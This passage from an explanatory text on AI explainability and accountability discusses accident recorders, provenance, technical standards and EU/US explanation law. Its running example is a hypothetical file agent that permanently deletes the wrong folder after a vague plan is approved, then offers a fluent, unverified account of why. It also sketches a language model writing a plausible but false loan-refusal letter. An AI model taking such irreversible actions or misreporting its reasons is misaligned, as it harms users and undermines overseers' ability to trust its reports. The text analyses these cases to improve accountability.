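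These conditions are matters of degree, so a serious injury can justify requiring an explanation on weaker suspicion. Requiring a toaster to explain why the bread was ready would not meet them, and might stop a company from making a smart toaster. For loans, society may accept a slightly less accurate program if people can check that it doesn't discriminate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, AI systems should have to explain themselves whenever a human in the same position would.

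They are confident that this is feasible because they assume AI systems are reproducible. That is reasonable for a loan model, which takes a fixed list of inputs and returns one decision. But a language-model agent may act differently given the same request twice, and its surroundings may have changed since the first run. To test a single factor, an investigator would have to restore the surroundings and repeat the run many times.

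### The wrong folder

Suppose an employee asks the company's file assistant, an agent with access to the shared drive, to delete the old copy of a client project. The drive has two folders, "Harbour", where the employee works every day, and "Harbour 2", a forgotten backup. The agent shows a one-line plan, "Delete the old copy of the Harbour project", and the employee approves it. The agent then deletes Harbour because that folder has the earlier creation date. The company had switched off the recycle bin to save storage, so a year's work is gone.

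The case easily meets all three conditions for demanding an explanation. Several people may demand one, and they need different things.

| Who asks | Who has to answer | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | The company, which deployed the agent | Which folder has gone, whether anyone can restore it, and who will make up for the loss |
| The company | The agent's developer | What the choice of folder depended on, whether the agent could do it again, and which setting would prevent it |
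| An investigator | The company, the developer and any other suppliers | The exact order of events, the software versions and settings, who chose them, and what each party knew beforehand |

When the employee complains, the agent replies, "I deleted Harbour because it was the older of the two copies. I should have checked with you first, and I'll be more careful in future." The reply is fluent and polite, and the reason it gives is in one sense true. It names a main factor in the decision, which is the first thing Doshi-Velez and colleagues ask an explanation to contain.

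The reply doesn't show that the agent picked Harbour because of its creation date. The agent might instead have picked it because it came first in the list. To find out, someone would have to restore both folders, swap their creation dates and see which one the agent deletes. The experiment could also show why the agent handled a similar request correctly a week earlier, when the folder with the earlier date really was the unused one.

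Other facts were never available to the agent, which had no record of who switched off the recycle bin or of two earlier complaints to the developer about the same mistake. A report built from the agent's log, using the methods described earlier, would be more reliable than the agent's own account, but it would leave out these facts too. The promise to be more careful is also worth little unless someone changes the software, because the agent may start its next task with no record of this conversation. The employee therefore needs a commitment from the company.

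### Flight recorders for robots

Aviation investigators use flight recorders, which log thousands of measurements, as well as the pilot's account. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, the ethical black box. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), it would record all the data relevant to an accident, including the internal states of the part of the program that applies the robot's ethical rules. An investigator could then find out exactly why the robot had made a wrong decision.

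That is realistic for a robot that reasons with explicit rules, because the recorded states would show which rules it applied. For a robot controlled by a neural network, the states would be long lists of numbers, and an investigator would still have to work out what they meant. The proposal also left open what to record, how often, for how long, and how to protect the privacy of people near the robot.

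In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) imagine a robot that helps an elderly woman live at home. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor while the robot, which should have called for help, wanders aimlessly. Without a recorder or an investigation procedure, her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong. Winfield and colleagues want an investigation to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

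The recorder's data would be only part of the evidence. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers, acting as investigators, interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then considered the testimony alongside the recorder's data. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) is a draft open standard for such recorders.

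Accident investigators, however, avoid assigning blame. In aviation, authorities may use the information from a major inquiry only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. Hospitals and airlines often run their internal inquiries the same way, so that staff will speak openly. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires possible consequences, so it can conflict with the aim of improving safety. An engineer at the file assistant's developer might describe the earlier complaints freely to a safety investigator but say much less to someone deciding who should pay. Whoever sets up a recorder therefore needs to decide beforehand who may use its data and for what.

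### Provenance for software agents

A software agent may combine one company's model with another's tools and a third company's settings, whereas a robot usually has one manufacturer. Each part of the agent may have passed its own safety check. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that when such a combination causes harm, each party can blame the others. They propose explicit provenance, a record that connects each step of a run to the components that produced it and each component to the party responsible for it. They want this record to let people measure each party's contribution, trace it through the run, and stop the agent before it does something irreversible.

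In their view, ordinary logs aren't enough because developers seldom document which components depend on which. Developers would have to map these dependencies in advance, record each step in a structured form, and have every party write down its obligations before anyone uses the agent.

Hu and colleagues define a party's causal contribution to a harm as

κ = (probability of the harm in the run as it happened) − (probability if that party's relevant decisions were removed or neutralised).

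A party is responsible only if it could also have foreseen the harm, judged by what a reasonably informed party in its role should have expected. A company therefore can't avoid responsibility by failing to investigate. Each party's share of the responsibility is proportional to κ if the harm was foreseeable and zero if it wasn't. Any responsibility that no individual party bears falls to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but failed to.

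In the lost folder example, suppose the employee would permanently lose the work in 60% of cases (an invented number) if the same situation occurred many times.

| Party | What could have been different | Probability of loss | κ | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agent compares the dates of the last edits | 20% | 0.4 | Yes |
| Company | The recycle bin stays on | 20% | 0.4 | Yes |
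| Employee | The request names the exact folder | 40% | 0.2 | No |

The developer and the company share the responsibility equally, assuming that none goes to institutions. A clearer request from the employee would have helped, but the employee has no share because nobody had warned them that the agent might misunderstand or that the deletion would be permanent.

This is a sensible way to organise an inquiry, but the formula can give the wrong result when either of two faults would have caused the harm alone. Suppose another supplier's cleanup program would have erased the same folder that night. Preventing only the agent's mistake or only the cleanup would not have saved the work, so both suppliers would get a κ of zero and the formula would assign their responsibility to institutions. Courts and investigators would be unlikely to accept that one supplier's carelessness excuses the other's.

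Hu and colleagues call κ a theoretical anchor and don't claim that anyone can observe it directly. Their experiments test an easier question, whether a monitor can tell from the first part of a run that an agent is likely to fail. On four collections of tasks, their trained monitors did much better than random scoring and an ordinary language model given no examples or extra training for the job. In web tasks, one warning sign was a search that didn't fit the task, which typically appeared a quarter of the way through and carried a failure risk of 51%. A monitor like this could be useful for pausing the file assistant before a permanent deletion.

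But predicting a failure is different from measuring who contributed to it. Hu and colleagues attribute the unsuitable search to the search tool's developer, for not setting its limits, and the agent's switch to an outside search engine to the platform's operator. These interpretations by the researchers are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them by removing either party's contribution and repeating the run.

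*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, makes a more modest claim for its records. They link each model call to the tools, decisions, human approvals and changes that followed, and mark which evidence is missing, but they aren't meant to show why the model acted. *Agent libOS* contrasts them with AttriGuard, which replays a run under altered conditions to infer whether an action came from the user's request or from untrusted material the agent had read. That distinction would matter if one of the files on the shared drive had contained a hidden instruction to delete the folder.

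### What the technical standards ask of builders

Three documents offer builders guidance based on some of these ideas. None is a law, though a contract or regulation can refer to them.

**IEEE 7001** is a standard that IEEE (2021), an international association of engineers, published to make transparency measurable and testable. It covers robots and vehicles as well as systems with no physical body, so it could apply to the file assistant. *IEEE P7001*, by Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), lists the standard's five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels of transparency for each audience, from minimally acceptable to stringent.

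In the draft, level 1 for users was a manual with example scenarios, and level 2 was interactive training. At level 3, users could ask why the system had just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 called for continuous explanations adapted to the user. A builder can use the levels to assess an existing system or to set requirements for a new one. With level 4, the employee could have asked in advance which folder the agent would delete, whereas level 3 would have helped only after the folder was gone.

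**NIST's four principles.** Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wrote these for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience understands them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
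- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Phillips and colleagues state that the first two principles don't require an explanation to be correct. The agent's apology satisfies both, since it gives a reason and the employee understands it. Only the third requires someone to check whether the agent really based its decision on the creation date. The fourth might have prevented the loss, because it would have required the agent to stop and ask if it recognised that it couldn't tell which folder was the old copy.

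**ISO/IEC TS 6254** asks builders to consider explainability from the first idea for a system until its retirement, to identify what each group wants from an explanation, and to evaluate the explanations during testing. Like Miller, it separates a rationale, which is what actually affected a decision, from a justification, which is grounds that would be enough to support it, but it counts either one as an explanation.

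ISO also allows explanations for end users to put comprehension ahead of faithfulness. This can make sense for a loan applicant who mainly wants to know what to change before applying again, but it is a poor basis for accountability, which depends on what actually led to the decision. If the company promises explanations that follow the specification, the employee should ask whether they will put comprehension or faithfulness first. A draft of the specification included an annex on concerns and limitations, with entries on over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload.

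### Who gets the blame after "Approve"

Explanations can also move responsibility to the wrong party. Winfield and colleagues, writing about robot accidents, mention research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures they only partly controlled. The employee is in a similar position, because the company can point out that the agent presented a plan and the employee approved it.

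Lima and colleagues describe how explanations may shift blame from developers to the system or to the people its decision affects. People judge one another partly by their reasons, so a program that gives reasons may seem like someone who could have chosen differently. An explanation can also give the impression that the people affected had control over the decision. If a refused applicant learns that more collateral would have secured the loan, the outcome may seem to have been within their control, even if they had no way of getting more. Developers choose what an explanation includes, so they could encourage either impression on purpose.

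The evidence for this is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed AI systems about as much as humans, whether or not the systems gave explanations, and other research on how reasons affect blame. They don't report an experiment in which adding an explanation shifted blame from one party to another. They also say little about people who approve an agent's plans, although they note that users may end up with responsibility that belongs to designers.

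The formula from Hu and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the approval screen had carried the warning "This agent can make mistakes", and the company argued that this made the loss foreseeable to the employee. The employee's κ of 0.2 would then count, and the shares would be 40% for the developer, 40% for the company and 20% for the employee. The warning would have reduced the companies' responsibility without making the deletion less likely.

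Hu and colleagues would probably reject the argument. They require meaningful information about the risk and don't expect users to have more technical knowledge than is reasonable. They also want builders to test with users whether consent is really informed. The warning would fail because it doesn't identify the folder at risk. The plan doesn't identify it either, since "Delete the old copy" only repeats the request, and the employee still wants the old copy deleted.

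Approval should sometimes count against a user. If the screen had stated that the agent was about to erase Harbour permanently and that someone had edited it that morning, the employee could have seen the mistake in seconds, and approving the deletion anyway would have been careless. Even then, the company would still share responsibility if it sent the employee dozens of such requests a day. Experiments show that people approve flawed plans and check less carefully as they tire, so a reasonably informed company should expect some bad approvals and keep the recycle bin on.

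An investigator can tell these cases apart only by knowing what the employee saw. Lima and colleagues recommend keeping records of the whole process, from the decision to commission a system to its use and any later audits. For an agent that asks permission, those records should include the approval screen exactly as it appeared, how many other requests the user received that day, and whether the user could practically have refused.

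## What does the law require AI systems to explain?

Laws that require explanations of automated decisions mostly cover decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a flat. Probably no law specifically requires anyone to tell the employee why the AI assistant deleted the wrong folder. Someone whose loan application was refused by a program has a stronger claim to an explanation, but their rights depend on where they live and sometimes on how much a human was involved in the refusal.

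### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions when a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22.

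For years, legal scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble, and not among the safeguards listed in Article 22. Articles 13 and 14 do require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved", but around the time they collect the data, when usually no decision has been made. They argued that the phrase could therefore only mean a general description of the system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

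The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too weak. When she asked how the assessment was made, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that, despite the refusal, indicated very good credit, and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally.

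An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK more information. The company provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the company had already done enough. CK went back to court, and the judges asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", covering how the automated process works and the result it produced for them. Its main reason, close to Selbst and Powles's, was that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand what led to it. Wachter and colleagues were right that recital 71 is not binding by itself, but the Court used it to interpret Article 15, which is binding.

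Even if its system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. An expert appointed in Austria had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, among other things. The Court ruled that a complex formula or algorithm is not enough, nor is a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and easy to understand.

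The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a contrastive explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without revealing how the algorithm works internally.

The words "actually applied" also, in effect, require the explanation to be faithful. If CK's real profile was bad but the one she received was good, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference. The expert had proposed checking the company's account by giving CK a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule over one year. The Court did not adopt this or any other test.

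Under the Court's ruling, a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR. An authority with the right expertise could therefore check an explanation against material that the person never sees.

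The judgment covers only automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, so a company may be able to avoid it by having a person make the final decision. The Court had already limited this option in *SCHUFA* (2023), where it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and it covers some decisions that people make with a system's help. Most of its demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that assess whether someone is creditworthy. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a regulation that the EU published in July postponed them (summarised in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to Cuatrecasas'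 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, chapter III, sections 1 to 3, will now apply to these systems from 2 December 2027.

The postponed sections include three duties that bear on explanations:

- **Article 13** requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it.
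- **Article 26** requires organisations to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

The human oversight required by Article 14 is demanding. In several of the experiments described earlier, explanations made people more likely to agree with advice whether it was right or wrong, so showing bank staff the system's reasons would not necessarily help them catch more bad refusals.

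Article 86 lets people demand an explanation when an organisation uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They must believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it mainly extends the right to decisions that humans make using a system's output.

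The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. The article is in chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so read literally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in chapter III, section 1, which is postponed until December 2027. A bank could argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover before then, so a refused applicant can be confident of this right only from that date.

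ComplexDiscovery reports that the new regulation left the transparency duties in Article 50 largely unchanged. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect. These duties do not require providers to explain why a system did something. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for marking content from systems that were already on the market in August.

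### American lenders and their reasons

In the US, lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Under Regulation B, citing the lender's internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

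These duties apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued guidance that held lenders responsible for the notices even when another company supplies the model. The duty comes from the act and the regulation, so it would still apply if the bureau withdrew that guidance.

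The bureau changed Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. But one of them makes the reasons less useful to some applicants, because Regulation B no longer recognises claims that a neutral-looking rule discriminates through its effects. An applicant may still learn from a notice that the lender used such a rule, but can no longer challenge its effects as discriminatory under the regulation.

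California's new rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't apply if a person reviews each decision, knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. They cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue.

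The company must notify people covered by the rules before it uses the technology on them. Afterwards, they can find out what the technology was for, how it processed their information, what output it produced and how the company used that output. With some exceptions, the company must also let them opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

California's rules will do little for most people who apply to a bank for a personal loan. The privacy act behind the rules exempts personal information already covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what a bank collects for such a loan. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers several kinds of data that California's rules exempt.

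### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into practice. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the new law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave the January start date.

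The law covers technology that affects the outcome of a decision about someone's access to things like credit, housing, work or insurance, if it plays more than a trivial part in that decision. If the decision goes against the person, the organisation has 30 days to send them a plain description of the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also tell them how to find out which system it used and where their data came from, how to correct wrong data, and how to ask for a human review. It must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have access to the main factors behind the system's output and must not simply defer to that output.

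The statute doesn't explicitly require the organisation to give its reasons, but the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would add this requirement. Under the draft, a notice that cites only "internal standards or policies" is insufficient, while one that names the applicant's credit score and length of employment is specific enough. If a reason depends on an inference about the person, the notice must identify the inference and the data behind it. An organisation that can't accurately explain the principal reasons for the technology's influence would break the rule, even if the technology is accurate. This would give organisations a strong incentive to avoid systems that nobody can explain.

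The department revised the draft in October, and the final rules were still pending at a public hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of the revised draft went beyond the statute and that companies had too little time to comply. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

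Colorado's law is weaker than the EU's in two ways. First, companies can withhold trade secrets as long as they tell the person they have withheld something, whereas in the EU they must show the material to an authority or a court. Second, people can't sue under the Colorado law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general usually has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix is possible.

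Some other state laws aim for transparency about safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect a year later, require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The frameworks describe how a company manages the risks of its models, but they don't give a refused applicant, or any other user, the reasons for a system's actions.

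### One refused loan

Suppose Dana applies online for a personal loan and a program refuses her without any human involvement. The program gives points for four facts and approves anyone who scores at least 65. Dana scores 54. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Fact about Dana | Her points | Average of people who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments take 45% of her income | 8 | 20 | 12 |
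| Seven months in her current job | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| No missed payments in the past year | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| Six years of credit history | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Total | 54 | 68 | 62 |

The program gives at least 20 points to people whose debt payments take less than 30% of their income, and never more than 15 for time in a job. An inadequate explanation would be:

> Thank you for your application. Our AI system has carefully assessed your circumstances. Unfortunately, you did not meet our internal lending standards because your overall score was too low.

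This sounds considerate but gives only the two reasons that Regulation B specifically rejects. It would also fail in the EU, because Dana can't tell from it which of her data the program used. Sending her the full scoring formula wouldn't be enough there either if the formula was complex.

An adequate explanation could be:

> A computer program refused your loan without human involvement. It used your debt payments and time in your current job, which you told us, and your missed payments and length of credit history, which a credit agency gave us. You scored 54 points and needed 65. The main reasons were that debt payments take 45% of your income and that you have been in your job for only seven months. The program would have approved the loan if your debt payments had taken less than 30% of your income and everything else had been the same. More time in your job would not have been enough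 by itself. You can correct these facts, tell us why you disagree, and ask a member of staff to review the decision.

US federal law requires less than this. The bank could use two phrases from Regulation B's sample form, "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "length of employment", along with standard text about the applicant's rights. Those phrases are accurate, but Dana wouldn't learn from them that her debts were the only factor that could have changed the result on its own. If she lived in Colorado, the bank would also have to tell her how to find out the program's name, version and developer, and how to exercise her rights to correct data and request a review. It could add this to the federal notice.

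A letter that only looks adequate is more worrying. Suppose the bank used a language model to write Dana's letter from her application, without giving it her points. The letter might say that her short time in the job was the main reason and that she could expect approval after two years there. It would be specific, polite and plausible, since lenders do consider time in a job. But it would be wrong, because even the maximum score for time in a job would bring her total to only 63 points, too few for approval. The letter would break the accuracy requirements in both the EU and the US, and Dana might not find out until she applied again.

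Her rights could also change if a loan officer looked at the score and made the final decision.

| Rule | When it applies | Does it still cover Dana if an officer decides? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | since 2018 | Only if the officer adds little to the score |
| AI Act, Article 86 | with certainty only from 2 December 2027 | Yes, if the officer used the score and the refusal affects her significantly |
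| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | already in force | Yes |
| California's rules | from 1 January 2027 | No, if the officer's review is thorough enough, and they exempt most bank data anyway |
| Colorado's law | from 1 January 2027 | Yes, if the score affected the outcome |

### Accuracy without a test

Regulation B's commentary, Colorado's draft and the GDPR as the Court interprets it all require explanations to be accurate. None of them prescribes a test of whether an explanation is faithful, such as changing Dana's debts and running the program again, or checking whether people who have read the letter can predict the program's other decisions. They don't require user studies either, although the GDPR requires explanations to be easy to understand.

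Regulation B's commentary describes how a lender that uses a scoring system may choose which reasons to give. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Dana's two largest shortfalls are her debt payments (12 points) and her time in the job (6) under the first method, but her credit history (7) and her debt payments (4) under the second.

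The bank may use either method, so it could lawfully name her credit history as the main reason. But raising her points for credit history to the average of all applicants would bring her total only to 61, and the program would still refuse her. Both lists name factors that the program scored, but they differ in how well they show Dana what kept her from getting the loan. The commentary doesn't require the bank to check this. Both methods also depend on each factor having its own points, which isn't true of a neural network in which the effect of one factor depends on the others.

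The rules therefore rely on someone noticing that an explanation is wrong. CK could tell because her good score contradicted the refusal. The language model's letter would give Dana no such clue. The records that the laws require may help an investigator if they contain enough to reconstruct the decision. Colorado makes organisations keep compliance records for at least three years, and the AI Act will make them keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months.

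### Assistants that act for their own users

The bigger gap concerns agents that carry out tasks for their users. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to SAM's purchase of the bus ticket, because the decision had no legal or similarly significant effect on SAM's owner. The owner could ask for the personal data that SAM's provider holds, which might include part of the log, but the GDPR wouldn't oblige the provider to explain why SAM chose the bus. Ordinary personal assistants aren't on the AI Act's high-risk list. The provider does have to make sure the owner knows that SAM is an AI system, which the owner already knew.

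Colorado's law excludes software that answers people's questions or makes recommendations, if it isn't intended for important decisions about people and its terms of use forbid using it for them. The law also excludes routine scheduling. Colorado has passed a separate law on chatbots. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists that law's main duties, which include estimating users' ages, protecting minors and responding to signs of suicide risk, but not explaining what an assistant did.

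The employee whose file assistant deleted a year's work lost much more than a bus fare, but these laws wouldn't cover the deletion either, because the assistant didn't evaluate the employee or refuse them anything. The company might have a contract that requires the developer to investigate, and someone who sued over the loss might obtain the logs through the court. The technical standards discussed earlier describe explanations for users, but they are voluntary.

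The laws cover plans even less than actions. California and Colorado both require notice before an organisation uses automated technology for an important decision, but the notice describes the technology and the person's rights, not what the system is about to do in their case. None of the laws discussed here requires an assistant to show its user a plan before it acts, or to report afterwards where it departed from one. SAM has a "please explain" button only because its developer chose to include one.
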